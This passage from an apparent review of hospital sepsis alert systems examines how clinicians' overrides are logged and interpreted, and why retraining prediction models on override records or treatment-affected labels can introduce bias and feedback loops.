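The list of reasons did not include "already being treated", so a trainee who had started antibiotics an hour earlier had no accurate answer to give. The quickest way past the alert was to open the chart without taking any action. Of the 67 trainees who found the alert or the order page unhelpful, 46 complained of alerts about patients already on treatment, and 23 asked for an option to say so. Recording a reason would have silenced the alert temporarily, but the screen did not show this, and 36 of the 80 trainees who knew the alert did not know how to suppress it. Only 14% of the hospital's trainees answered the survey, and those annoyed by the alert were probably more likely to reply.

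When a clinician refuses an alert with the reason "not my patient", it usually indicates a fault in the alert rule. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists an alert meant for doctors admitting patients to hospital that also fired by accident when an outpatient provider opened the record. Refusals of that alert can't be used to assess anyone's medical judgement.

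Postponements can easily be mislabeled as overrides, even when a log has a separate category for deferrals. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which fired 1,243 times. Its log recorded 15% of firings as deferrals ("remind me next visit") and 60% as overrides. But in 650 of the 742 overrides, the doctor had chosen "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". A doctor who chooses one of these sensible next steps has not yet rejected anything. Only the remaining 12% of overrides could be firm refusals, and in some of those the doctor ordered a different dose.

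### One log, several override rates

TREWS, the Johns Hopkins system that shows an icon in the patient list, has unusually detailed records of how providers answered its alerts. Between April 2018 and March 2020, it screened 469,419 hospital stays at five hospitals and raised an alert in 31,591 of them. A provider answered 28,243 of those alerts (89%) and confirmed sepsis in 10,644, or 38% of those answered. Henry and colleagues give the same alert count and percentages in their published interview study.

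The researchers counted only "confirm" and "dismiss" as answers. They presumably counted a paused alert that nobody returned to as unanswered, so the counts do not show how often providers paused alerts.

Someone who wanted an override rate for TREWS could choose from several:

| Measure | Alerts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never answered, as a share of all alerts | 3,348 of 31,591 | 11% |
| Dismissed, as a share of all alerts | 17,599 of 31,591 | 56% |
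| Dismissed, as a share of answered alerts | 17,599 of 28,243 | 62% |
| Dismissed or never answered, as a share of all alerts | 20,947 of 31,591 | 66% |
| Not confirmed within three hours, as a share of all alerts | 23,004 of 31,591 | 73% |

Papers on alerts mix ignored alerts with overridden ones. *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* (Sperber, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which between 49% and 96% of alerts were "ignored or overridden". A hospital at the top of that range might have a poor model whose alerts doctors consider and reject, or a good model whose alerts nobody opens, and the two problems would need different fixes.

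Repeated alerts also distort the override rate. Sperber and colleagues report that nurses at Duke ignored 86% of alerts from NEWS, the bedside score for general deterioration, and described unaccepted alerts firing again on the same patient. If a nurse makes one decision and the alert fires six times, the log may show six overrides. The TREWS figures count each stay once, so they can't be compared directly with a count of firings.

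### Comparing the answers with the chart

The Johns Hopkins team later worked out which patients had sepsis by a rule applied to their records. The rule looked for symptoms and orders that pointed to a suspected infection, together with organ dysfunction within 48 hours of them, and made allowance for other illnesses that could explain the dysfunction. Of the 9,805 stays that met it, TREWS had raised an alert in 8,033 (82%). Setting the providers' answers against the rule gives this table:

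| Provider's answer | Met the definition | Did not meet it | Total | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 | 51% |
| Dismissed | 2,215 | 15,384 | 17,599 | 13% |
| No answer | 430 | 2,918 | 3,348 | 13% |
| Total | 8,033 | 23,558 | 31,591 | 25% |

Patients whom providers confirmed were four times as likely to meet the definition as those they dismissed, so the answers clearly contain information. Providers' judgements matched the rule on 74% of answered alerts, but chance alone would have produced 56% agreement because most alerted patients did not have sepsis by either standard. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

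There are good reasons not to treat the chart rule as the truth, so the table's 5,256 apparent false confirmations and 2,215 apparent missed cases may not all be errors.

One is timing, because a clinician responding to a TREWS alert judges whether the patient has sepsis now, while the table classifies the whole stay. Suppose a doctor dismisses an alert on Monday because the patient is dehydrated, and on Thursday the patient develops sepsis from an infected drip. The dismissal was correct, but the table still counts it among the 2,215.

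Like the Sepsis-3 label, the chart rule depends partly on what staff ordered. Confirming an alert tends to lead to such orders, so some of the agreement in the table is circular. Dismissing an alert for a patient with undiagnosed sepsis could even be counted as correct if the patient got no work-up.

The providers' answers aren't a definitive standard either. Providers are busy and sometimes answer before the test results are back. A doctor may also reasonably use "sepsis" for a severe infection that falls just short of the rule's cutoff, which would account for some of the 5,256.

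Late answers shouldn't be pooled with first impressions, because they partly report what has already happened. About 11% of the answers (3,223) came more than six hours after the alert, when the doctor might well have had results and seen the patient respond to treatment. Among patients who met the definition, providers confirmed 73% of the alerts they answered within an hour but only 63% of those they answered after six hours.

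The row for unanswered alerts is a little surprising because the share of patients with sepsis is almost identical to the share among dismissed alerts. Providers may have glanced at the patient list and ignored the alerts they thought unlikely, which would make not answering a form of dismissal. But patients without sepsis also tend to leave hospital sooner, which gives staff less time to answer. The log doesn't show which explanation applies, and 430 patients with sepsis is too many for a hospital to assume that unanswered alerts were dismissed.

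### Right and wrong overrides

Whether an override was right depends on what the clinician could have known at the time, so somebody has to read the record. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, did this for drug alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh, where doctors overrode 95% of about 4.4 million alerts. Two pharmacists independently reviewed the records behind 307 of the overrides, resolved their disagreements, and judged 79% appropriate. In an earlier pilot, the kappa between their separate judgements was 0.71, well above the agreement between doctors and the chart rule at Johns Hopkins.

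Much of the 95% override rate came from bad rules. For example, a doctor prescribing nine milligrams of warfarin had to combine tablets of different strengths, which could trigger several duplicate-drug warnings. The pharmacists reviewed similar numbers of most kinds of alert, regardless of how common each kind was. When each kind is weighted by how often doctors overrode it, the share of overrides that were appropriate rises to about 87%.

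For alerts about newly recorded drug allergies, the pharmacists found only 43% of overrides appropriate. A hospital that looked only at the overall rate would have missed this danger, because these alerts were a tiny fraction of the total and doctors overrode them less often than most other alerts.

A sepsis team could review a sample of its own dismissals in the same way, if the reviewers see only the record as it stood when the doctor answered the alert. Reviewers who know that the patient later died of sepsis will find warning signs in almost any chart.

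### Dismissals of patients who had sepsis

The Johns Hopkins researchers also studied when providers dismissed alerts on patients who did have sepsis. They included 2,463 patients who met the chart definition, had no antibiotic order before the alert, had a provider respond to the alert within three hours, and then received a substantial course of antibiotics. Providers dismissed 712 of these alerts (29%).

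In a slightly larger group of 3,775 patients with sepsis, the team also examined which factors were associated with getting any answer within three hours. The figures below are risk ratios with 95% confidence intervals, each adjusted for the other factors. A ratio of 1.28 means an answer within three hours was 28% more likely when the factor was present.

| Factor | Prompt answer | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|
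| Few typical signs of sepsis | 0.99 (0.96–1.03) | 1.28 (1.06–1.45) |
| High acute severity | 0.97 (0.94–1.01) | 1.46 (1.28–1.66) |
| Patient over 70 | 1.06 (1.03–1.10) | 0.69 (0.60–0.75) |
| Evening shift | 0.98 (0.95–1.00) | 1.20 (1.09–1.33) |
| Night shift | 1.01 (0.97–1.04) | 1.19 (1.07–1.36) |
| Many alerts on the unit in the past 24 hours | 0.94 (0.91–0.96) | 1.01 (0.90–1.13) |
| Emergency department provider | 1.22 (1.14–1.32) | 0.47 (0.40–0.54) |
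| Provider answered another alert in the past 30 days | 1.22 (1.19–1.26) | 0.66 (0.56–0.73) |

"Few typical signs" means that the patient had no more than one of raised lactate, an abnormal white cell count and an abnormal temperature. It makes sense that doctors would reject alerts more often for these patients and for younger ones. A model could also be most useful for these two groups, because doctors are least likely to think of sepsis in them unprompted.

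The result for severity is more worrying. The sickest patients usually have several things wrong with them, any of which can seem to explain the abnormal measurements, and they have the least time to spare if that explanation is wrong.

Higher alert volume was associated with fewer responses but not with more dismissals. For alert fatigue, this suggests that staff on units with many alerts left slightly more of them unanswered but judged the rest much as before. The effect was small, at about 6%, and the study was observational. An override rate that counted unanswered alerts as dismissals would have hidden this difference.

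The evidence on shifts is weaker than it looks in the table. Before adjustment, the evening ratio was 1.04, which is compatible with no difference. The adjusted ratio for the day shift was also above 1, at 1.12, which is odd because the three shifts cover all 24 hours and cannot all be worse than average. The researchers suggest that a busy doctor finds it quicker to dismiss an alert than to assess the patient and fill in the page. That may be true, but the number of recent admissions, which they used to measure how busy a unit was, made no difference to dismissals.

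The link with experience may arise because doctors learn to trust the alert by using it, or because those who already trust it are more likely to keep answering.

The researchers included only patients who received antibiotics within 24 hours of the alert. These 712 cases therefore leave out the worst mistakes, in which a clinician dismissed the alert and a patient with sepsis waited more than a day for antibiotics or never got them.

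### Reason codes and comments

A count of dismissals doesn't show why staff dismissed the alerts, so many systems ask for a reason. At the Riyadh hospitals, a doctor who overrode a drug alert had to choose one from a menu. In about four in five of the 4.2 million overrides, the choice didn't explain the decision. Doctors chose "no overridden reason selected", which the software accepted, for 38% of overrides, and "physician approved override", which only restates that a physician overrode the alert, for another 43%.

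Doctors could also type an explanation, but they did so for 0.3% of overrides, and 68% of what they typed was nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Doctors evidently fill in a field when it is compulsory, but they enter whatever will close the window.

Voluntary comments are more useful. Doctors who received the blood-pressure alert wrote 98, about one for every 13 times it fired. Some said that another physician was handling the problem or that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug, while others disagreed with the recommendation or complained about the interruption. A reader could act on most of these comments by changing who gets the alert or exempting patients with a known intolerance.

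Sorting comments by hand takes time, and *Why do users override alerts?* explores using a large language model to summarise them. This is a sensible use of such a model because a bad summary harms no patient and staff can check it against the original comments. Getting people to write comments worth summarising is harder.

A short list of specific reasons, such as "recent surgery" or "heart failure more likely", with space for an optional comment will probably work better than a long compulsory form. Including "clinical judgement" on the list wouldn't help, because it fits every override.

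### A log that separates the cases

The fields below are a proposal for a usable log, based on the studies above. They are not an established standard, and the patient is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Patient | Woman, 68, one day after bowel surgery |
| Model version | 2.3, tuned on local records in March |
| Score and threshold | 31, with alerts at 25 or above |
| Inputs as seen at 14:15 | Pulse 112 (taken 14:02); temperature 38.1 °C (13:50); white cells 14,200 per microlitre (06:10); lactate missing; no cultures ordered |
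| Recipient | Surgical resident, member of the treating team |
| Times | Fired 14:15; shown 14:31; closed 14:31; reopened 14:52; answered 14:58 |
| Disposition | Disagree, not sepsis at present |
| Reason | Recent surgery. Comment: "Pain badly controlled, belly soft. Will re-examine at 18:00." |
| Muting | Until 18:00 |
| Later orders | Pain relief 15:05; lactate and blood cultures 18:20; antibiotics 18:40 |
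| Later outcome | Met Sepsis-3 at 21:40; went home on day 9 |
| Review | Two doctors, unaware of the outcome, judged the dismissal reasonable |

The full record shows that the resident examined the patient, found a likely explanation and set a time to look again. The second examination led to cultures, and the patient received antibiotics three hours before meeting the definition of sepsis. A log with only "alert overridden, patient had sepsis" would have made the resident look careless.

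The times need separate entries because they measure different failures. The 16 minutes before anybody saw the alert were a delivery problem. The closing at 14:31 might itself have counted as an override, even though the resident was on the way to see the patient. In this case the software let the resident reopen the alert, which the doctors and nurses in Chicago could not do.

"Inputs as seen" means a saved copy of the values the model used, including which ones were missing. The record may later show something different from what the model had. If a laboratory takes blood at 13:55 and reports the result at 14:40, but the record files the result under 13:55, a later reader will think the model had it at 14:15. Staff also correct typing errors. Without the saved copy, nobody can tell whether the doctor and the model were using the same facts when they disagreed.

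The model version and alert threshold matter because hospitals change both. If a hospital raises its threshold in June and dismissals fall in July, the new threshold may explain the drop even if doctors respond to alerts as they did before.

The list of dispositions should match what clinicians do: "not sepsis", "too early to say, ask me again at a set time", "already being treated", "starting treatment" and "not my patient". The software should record "closed" and "no response" automatically and exclude them from the count of disagreements. "Not my patient" should forward the alert to someone responsible for the patient, since otherwise the log will contain a response even though no doctor is looking at the alert.

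Staff should not have to enter information the computer already has. The computer can copy the recipient's role and the later orders from the patient's record. It can often detect "already being treated" by checking for a recent antibiotic order, and then it may not need to send the alert.

The recorded outcome has to include the definition of sepsis used, because a patient can meet one definition and not another. The entry should also include the time of onset, so that a reader can see that this dismissal came almost seven hours before onset.

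### What staff do not record

Even a well-designed log contains only what people are willing to enter, and they tend to choose the easiest answer whether or not it is true. At UC San Diego, nurses closed only about 5.9% of COMPOSER's alerts without an answer, and the pattern of responses held steady for five months, according to Boussina and colleagues. More than half the answers were "will notify MD immediately", but the entry does not show whether the nurse did so. That answer also muted the alert for longer than "no infection suspected" did, so a nurse who just wanted to silence the alert had a reason to choose it. Most nurses probably did call the doctor, and a hospital could check by comparing the answers with the time of the next message or order.

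The log can also miss treatment ordered outside the tool, since TREWS let providers order antibiotics without opening its page. The Johns Hopkins team studied how promptly providers answered alerts for 3,775 patients with sepsis. For 740 of these patients, no provider answered within three hours, but all 740 received antibiotics within a day of the alert. Some of their doctors may have acted on the alert without recording it, and others may never have noticed it. Matching the log against orders would show which patients were treated, but not whether their doctors followed the alert or decided on treatment independently.

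Conversations leave even less of a record. If a nurse asks a doctor across the desk, "Is she septic?", and the doctor shakes their head, the nurse has obtained a real second opinion, but the log will contain either nothing or a dismissal by the nurse.

Beyond the legal requirements for record-keeping, there is also fear of how others will use the record. Several clinicians whom Henry and colleagues interviewed worried that regulators might use systems like TREWS to standardise care even when the clinician disagreed with the alert, which they thought could lead to overtreatment. A regulator doing this would ask for a file of dismissals with names and outcomes.

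Clinicians who expect to be blamed for a missed case will tend to confirm an alert. British maternity staff describe something similar with a written sepsis guideline in *Clinicians’ decision-making about broad-spectrum antibiotic prescribing for suspected maternal sepsis during childbirth*. One obstetrician said of giving the antibiotics, "You don't have to think it; it's not really a decision". Another spoke of a fear of missing sepsis. If doctors feel the same about an alert, they will confirm it and treat the patient, and their caution will be logged as agreement. Haste may instead lead them to dismiss alerts, and a hospital can't assume that the two errors cancel out.

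Keeping the override log separate from staff discipline would help. Managers mostly need unit-wide figures, such as how many alerts reached the wrong person, and can leave individual names to a small group that reviews a sample of cases.

Clinicians also need feedback from the log. Henry and colleagues asked what would persuade clinicians to act on an alert before any symptoms were apparent. Some said clinical trials, and others said the experience of dismissing an alert on a patient who later turned out to have sepsis. A hospital could provide that experience by privately telling doctors what happened to the patients whose alerts they dismissed. It should report correct dismissals too, because a doctor who hears only about misses will soon learn to confirm every alert. At Johns Hopkins, correct dismissals outnumbered apparent misses by about seven to one under the chart definition.

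## Using override records to retrain the model

A hospital with a good log of overrides can use it to find faults in the alert rules, adjust the threshold, predict which alerts staff will dismiss, or train the sepsis model itself. These four uses require very different data. Repeated "not my patient" answers are enough to show that an alert goes to the wrong people. But to train a sepsis model, a hospital has to know which patients had sepsis, and it can't determine that from a dismissal alone.

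### Finding faults and moving the threshold

Finding faulty rules is the safest use of override records, because somebody can check a suspect rule before changing it. If doctors dismiss nearly every alert that one rule sets off, an analyst can rerun the alert system on old records with and without that rule. In *Sepsis surveillance*, Amland, Burghart and Overhage (2019) ran this kind of test for Cerner, which sells record software. They applied a rule-based sepsis alert to 15.1 million data points from 14,917 adults and found that one criterion, a fall in systolic blood pressure, triggered too easily and was unreliable. They did not need override data, but counting dismissals by rule would be an easy way to choose which rule to test first.

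*Reducing patient mortality, length of stay and readmissions*, by McCoy and Das, describes a machine learning alert at Cape Regional Medical Center, a 242-bed hospital in New Jersey. The alert, made by Das's company Dascena, at first prompted a call to a clinician whenever a patient scored 80 or more out of 100. Staff said this produced more bedside checks than they could do, so the project team changed the threshold to flag fewer patients and added a six-hour snooze. The team also sent emergency department alerts to a charge nurse or coordinator, who could respond faster than a doctor coming from another unit. These changes came out of regular meetings, and the paper describes no retraining of the model.

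A log of dismissals can support raising the alert threshold but not lowering it. If alerts start at a score of 25 and doctors dismiss almost all of those between 25 and 30, the hospital can estimate what it would lose by starting at 30. It can't estimate what it would gain by starting at 20, because the log has no responses to scores below 25.

### Predicting dismissals

A hospital could also train a separate model to predict which alerts clinicians will dismiss, and hold back those likely to be dismissed. The override log provides the correct labels for training this model because it records dismissals. The model should work well for alerts that reach the wrong person or concern patients already on antibiotics.

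Filtering out alerts that doctors are likely to dismiss is much riskier where they dismiss alerts because they disagree about the diagnosis. At Johns Hopkins, a filter that predicted every dismissal perfectly would have removed 56% of the TREWS alerts, including those for 28% of the flagged patients who met the chart definition of sepsis. Once the hospital holds back a certain kind of alert, doctors also can't confirm any alerts of that kind, so the log will never contain evidence that the filter was wrong.

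### Why agreement is not sepsis

The most ambitious use is to train the sepsis model on the dispositions, with "confirm" standing for sepsis and "dismiss" for no sepsis. The trained model would then estimate how likely a doctor is to confirm an alert, which is

P(confirm) = P(sepsis) × P(confirm if sepsis) + P(no sepsis) × P(confirm if no sepsis)

Suppose a quarter of flagged patients have sepsis, whether or not they have a fever. Doctors confirm 80% of the true cases with a fever but only 40% of those without, and in both groups they wrongly confirm 20% of the patients who do not have sepsis. A model trained to predict these confirmations would learn a score of 35% for patients with a fever (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2) and 25% for those without, although both groups have the same risk. It would therefore rank patients without a fever lower, even though doctors are more likely to miss sepsis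 in that group.

Testing the model against later dispositions would not reveal the problem, because the model would predict those dispositions well. At Johns Hopkins, providers dismissed alerts more often for severely ill patients with sepsis and for those with few typical signs, so a model trained on their responses would probably learn to assign lower risk scores to both groups. It would also learn nothing about the 1,772 patients who met the sepsis definition without ever triggering an alert.

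Asking clinicians for more corrections could make them trust the model less. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) reports an experiment outside medicine in which giving feedback could lower people's trust in a system and their impression of its accuracy, whether or not the system then improved. Perhaps people notice more errors when they have to look for them.

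### How an alert changes the label

Hospitals could ignore the dispositions and retrain the model on a label from the patient's record, such as Sepsis-3, but alerts affect that record by changing what staff do.

Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have an infection that would lead to organ dysfunction without treatment, so the true PPV is 20%. Prompt treatment prevents this in 50 of the 200, who therefore never meet the definition of sepsis and count as healthy in the record. Another 80 patients have organ dysfunction from a different cause, such as heart failure. Because of the alert, their doctors take cultures and give antibiotics, so these patients count as septic in the record.

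| | Labelled septic | Labelled healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would develop sepsis if untreated | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Would not | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

The apparent PPV of 23% is fairly close to the true value, even though 130 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel in the total. A manager who compared this year's PPV with last year's might not notice a problem. But the errors would still distort training because they affect different patients. The model would learn to give lower scores to patients who do well with early treatment and higher scores to patients with heart failure.

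### What repeated retraining does

Suppose the 50 prevented cases all come from 100 flagged patients with similar records, for instance a urinary infection and slightly low blood pressure. Prompt treatment reduces the number who develop organ dysfunction from 60 to 10. The hospital sends an alert when the predicted risk is 15% or more, and retrains the model every year on the latest year's records.

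| Year | Predicted risk | Alert | Patients who develop sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Yes | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | No | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | Yes | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | No | 60% |

Every other year, 50 patients develop organ dysfunction that an alert would have prevented. The swings would be smaller in a real hospital, because doctors treat many such patients without an alert. Training on all past years instead of only the latest one would delay this problem, but in this example the predicted risk would still fall below 15% at the tenth retraining.

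The number of false cases grows from 80 with retraining instead of rising and falling. Suppose the 80 come from 200 flagged patients with heart failure, so that 40% of that group has a sepsis label. The retrained model scores such patients higher and now also flags 100 similar patients who previously scored just below the threshold. If staff respond as before, 40 of those 100 patients get cultures and antibiotics, and the next training set contains 120 false cases. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a self-fulfilling feedback loop, in which the model leads to decisions that confirm its predictions.

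Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, proved a general version of the swing. They write each new score as a function of the one before:

new score = h(old score)

The function h slopes downwards because a higher score leads to more treatment and so to fewer bad outcomes. The prediction and the result agree at exactly one score. If the slope of h there is −1 or steeper, the scores eventually alternate between two values, unless they start at the point of agreement. If staff respond gently enough to changes in the score, the scores settle. The example swings so badly because an alert threshold produces an abrupt response, with no action at 14% and full action at 15%.

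Scores that settle after repeated retraining can also be misleading. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, where the amount of treatment depends on the score. The score might settle at 30%. That prediction is accurate, because a 30% score leads to mild treatment, which leaves a 30% risk. But the patient needed the full treatment that a 50% score would have prompted.

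Liley and colleagues also show that a better method of fitting the model can appear to perform worse once staff act on its scores. A hospital might therefore reject an update that improved the model.

### Selective labels

The worked example assumes that staff eventually identify every patient who develops sepsis. In practice, hospitals know more about the outcomes of patients whom staff investigated, a problem called selective labels. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation of Epic's second model could not include sepsis that staff never treated.

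Suppose that 100 patients have sepsis without a fever. If the model flags them, staff take cultures from 90 and give them antibiotics. If it doesn't, staff do this for only 60, and the other 40 get better or die under another diagnosis. When the model misses these patients, fewer of them are labelled as septic in the data used to retrain it, so the retrained model will give the group even lower scores. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) describes this as learning from partial feedback, because the new training data depend on earlier decisions. The feedback loop would disappear if the hospital added every patient's true outcome to the training set regardless of what staff had decided, but nobody knows the true outcome for the 40.

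Retraining on more data may not correct a model's bias. In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), researchers repeatedly retrained an image classifier on a mix of human labels and its own. Over 90 rounds, the training set grew from 50,000 images to 500,000. Overall accuracy rose by 2.4% when the classifier supplied half the new labels, and by 1.6% when it supplied 80%. But its initial tendency to label too many images as dogs got worse in both cases, and faster at 80%. Classifying images is very different from predicting sepsis, but the result is a reason not to judge a retrained model by its average accuracy alone.

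### Simulations of clinical feedback

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, show how far successful treatment can distort a clinical model's results. They took a published model that predicts deterioration in hospital and altered its data as if clinicians had acted on the predictions. In the altered data, some previously untreated patients whom the model had flagged received treatment, and the treatment prevented the bad outcome for some of them. The researchers varied the proportion of these patients who were treated and the proportion of treated patients whose bad outcome was prevented, then tested the unchanged model against the altered outcomes.

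The model's AUROC started at 0.86. When clinicians treated nearly every flagged patient and treatment nearly always worked, it fell to 0.24, far worse than chance, because high-scoring patients became the least likely to come to harm. This is an extreme case, and sepsis treatment is nowhere near that effective, but a smaller drop could easily lead a hospital to retrain or abandon a useful model.

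*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes models that stay accurate after deployment even though using them has harmed patients. For instance, if doctors give up on patients who are predicted to die, more of those patients will die and the predictions will look right. But if a model gets worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients, that may be a sign that staff are using it well.

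One hospital model can also interfere with another. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023) reports simulations of retraining a model, introducing one model after another, and acting on one while a second is running. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the models predicted acute kidney injury and death using intensive care data, and their use could impair their own performance and that of other models. For example, if a sepsis alert led to treatment that prevented kidney failure, the kidney model would seem to have raised a false alarm. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, one of the researchers calls this "a model-eat-model world" and recommends that hospitals track which patients a prediction has affected. The log proposed in the previous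 section would do that for sepsis alerts.

### Expert chart review

The most direct remedy is to have experts read a sample of records and decide who had sepsis. They could identify most of the 80 patients with heart failure in the worked example. The 50 prevented cases are harder to identify, because the experts can see that a patient had an infection and recovered but can only guess what would have happened without treatment.

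The sample has to include patients who never triggered an alert. Yang and colleagues recommend mixing the records of patients with and without a recorded event, so that reviewers cannot tell which are which. Reviewing patients without an alert takes a lot of time and finds few cases, because most of them do not have sepsis. At the Michigan rates used earlier, about 2% of unflagged stays involved sepsis, so a review of 400 such stays would find roughly eight cases. If two doctors each spent 15 minutes on every record, the review would take them a combined 200 hours. Each case found would also have to represent about 200 among a year's unflagged stays, which makes the estimate imprecise.

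A review of this size is useful for testing a model but too small to train one from scratch. Dutta and colleagues trained a model on about 250,000 visits, far more than any panel of doctors could read. Dispositions can help reviewers choose records, since a confirmed alert without a sepsis label, or a dismissed alert with one, deserves a closer look than a case where the clinician and the label agree.

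A hospital in Palma de Mallorca got much further because it had a permanent team of sepsis experts. Borges-Sa, Giglio and colleagues (2026) report in *Hospital-Wide Sepsis Detection* that from 2014 to 2018 this team assessed possible cases within hours and confirmed sepsis in 11,864 of 218,715 hospital episodes. The researchers trained a model, BiAlert, on these judgements, and it had an AUROC of 0.95 on held-out episodes. Its labels are probably better than those from a simple search of the records, because experts examined each case at the time.

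They are still selective, because the team saw a patient only if one of six routes had identified them, such as an automated alert, a positive culture, a doctor's documented suspicion or admission to intensive care. Everyone else counted as not having sepsis, without a review. Of the model's 230 inputs, 168 came from the text of clinical notes, which may contain the suspicion that brought the patient to the team's attention. The researchers also used the 48 hours before diagnosis for septic patients but the first 48 hours of the stay for everyone else, so some of the AUROC of 0.95 may come from telling these periods apart.

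### Correcting for treatment

Instead of looking for better labels, researchers can estimate how many cases the alerts prevented and add them back. Ansari and colleagues derive a formula for this:

corrected PPV = observed PPV − (effect of the alerts on the sepsis rate ÷ share of patients flagged)

Suppose the 1,000 flagged patients in the worked example are among 10,000 in the hospital. The alerts prevented 50 cases, so they lowered the overall sepsis rate by 0.5 percentage points. If the labels had no other errors, the observed PPV would be 15%, and the formula would give 15% + (0.5% ÷ 0.1) = 20%, the correct value.

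But with the 80 false cases included, the observed PPV is 23% and the corrected PPV is 28%. The formula makes the estimate worse because it removes the error that was offsetting the one from the false cases. A hospital would need to deal with the false cases before using the formula.

The correction also depends on knowing how much treatment helps, and for sepsis the evidence is weak. To get an unbiased estimate, researchers must measure everything that affects both who gets treated and who gets worse, including whatever a doctor notices at the bedside. An error in the estimated effect changes the corrected PPV more when alerts lead to more extra treatment. If the estimate is off by five percentage points and every ten alerts lead to three extra treatments, the corrected PPV will be off by 1.5 points.

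In a simulation with a million patients and 100 clinicians, the corrected performance figures closely followed the true ones. But in that simulation, information that only the clinician could see did not affect who got treated, although it has a great deal of influence on a real ward. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, whereas Epic's sepsis model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Ansari and colleagues leave repeated predictions to future research. Their equations correct the performance figures for a whole group, not the label for each patient.

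A simpler idea is to add treatment to the model as another input. Ansari and colleagues warn that this can backfire. Doctors give antibiotics to patients who look ill, so an ordinary prediction model tends to associate antibiotics with higher risk, even when they reduce it.

### Silent mode and withheld alerts

A model in silent mode cannot influence staff, so it cannot affect its own labels. Dutta and colleagues ran the Epic model this way for five and a half months and checked its performance every week. They found no drift, and staff reactions to the scores could not have caused any. The labels are still selective, however, because doctors decide whom to investigate.

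Running a model silently is easy before launch and difficult afterwards. Wong and colleagues write that running both Epic models silently at the same time would have been ideal, but that their hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

A hospital that does not want to switch off all its alerts can withhold them from a random group of patients, called a holdout set, and retrain the model only on their data. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that although patients in the holdout set lose the benefit of the score, the resulting model is accurate for everyone else, whereas a badly retrained model is inaccurate for the whole population. They conclude that not having a holdout set may often be unethical.

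The holdout set must be just large enough to train a good model. Under simplifying assumptions, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total cost of this approach can grow in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. Eight times as many patients would then mean only four times the cost. If a method leaves a lasting error in everyone's score, its cost grows in proportion to N. Their example is a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Women in the holdout set would get ordinary care without the score.

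The hospital has to choose the holdout patients in advance and at random. It cannot instead use patients who had a high score but received no treatment, because doctors usually had a reason for not treating them.

A hospital with Michigan's rates would have to withhold alerts during 10,000 stays, about a tenth of a year's total, to collect about 410 cases of sepsis. About 250 of those patients would otherwise have triggered an alert. Staff would probably recognise sepsis in many of them anyway, and all of them would still get ordinary care, but some might wait longer for antibiotics. The 410 cases would be enough to test the model or adjust its scores, but not to train it from scratch.

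Ansari and colleagues are more hesitant about withholding alerts, especially once clinicians rely on them. A nurse used to getting alerts may take the absence of one as reassurance, so a patient in the holdout set could be worse off than in a hospital that had never had alerts. Staff should at least know that some patients are not covered. The ethical objection is weaker where nobody knows whether the alerts help, and hospitals have withheld sepsis prompts for that reason. Leisman, Deng and colleagues alternated the allocation of automated alerts every seven days for a year at one hospital to test whether the alerts led to more complete treatment.

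### Testing a new version beside the old

When a hospital gets a new version of its model, it can score the same patients with the old and new versions and compare the results. This takes few resources, and no patient goes without alerts. Wong and colleagues compared Epic's two models this way.

The comparison is fair only if the live version's alerts do not change the labels. As in the worked example, the alerts can add false cases and remove true ones, and nobody can tell in advance which effect will be larger. Here the second model also did better before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, so its lead is less likely to have come only from orders it had prompted.

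A better design would randomly assign patients or weeks to the old version or the new one. Every patient would still be covered, and the hospital could compare treatment times and deaths as well as accuracy. The study would need many patients, because two versions of the same model will often flag the same people.

### What hospitals do now

None of the deployed sepsis systems described so far is known to retrain its model on logged overrides, but vendors and hospitals may have tried this without publishing it. Cape Regional comes closest, having changed the threshold, the snooze and the routing in response to staff feedback.

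Epic's second model learns from each hospital's historical records, not from answers to alerts. At Mass General Brigham, Epic fixed the model's structure and settings, and the hospital group trained it on Sepsis-3 labels from January to May 2023. The model did not change during the evaluation. However, all four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study had used Epic's first model for alerts before they switched to the second. If their training records came from those years, the first model had influenced some of the labels used to train the second.

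Many hospitals would not know whether their model had got worse. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a 2023 review, found that 66% of studies done after a launch did not report the model's accuracy in live use. Of the three that did, one found an improvement and two found marked declines. *From Algorithm to Bedside* states that most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated.

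*SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes an example monitoring plan in which the hospital reviews the model every quarter and revalidates it if the AUROC drops below 0.72 or the condition's prevalence changes by more than 10%. Fixed limits like these are easy to follow, but they would give a small hospital many false alarms. If it has about 100 sepsis cases a quarter, and the 10% is a relative change, chance alone will set off the prevalence limit in roughly one quarter out of three.

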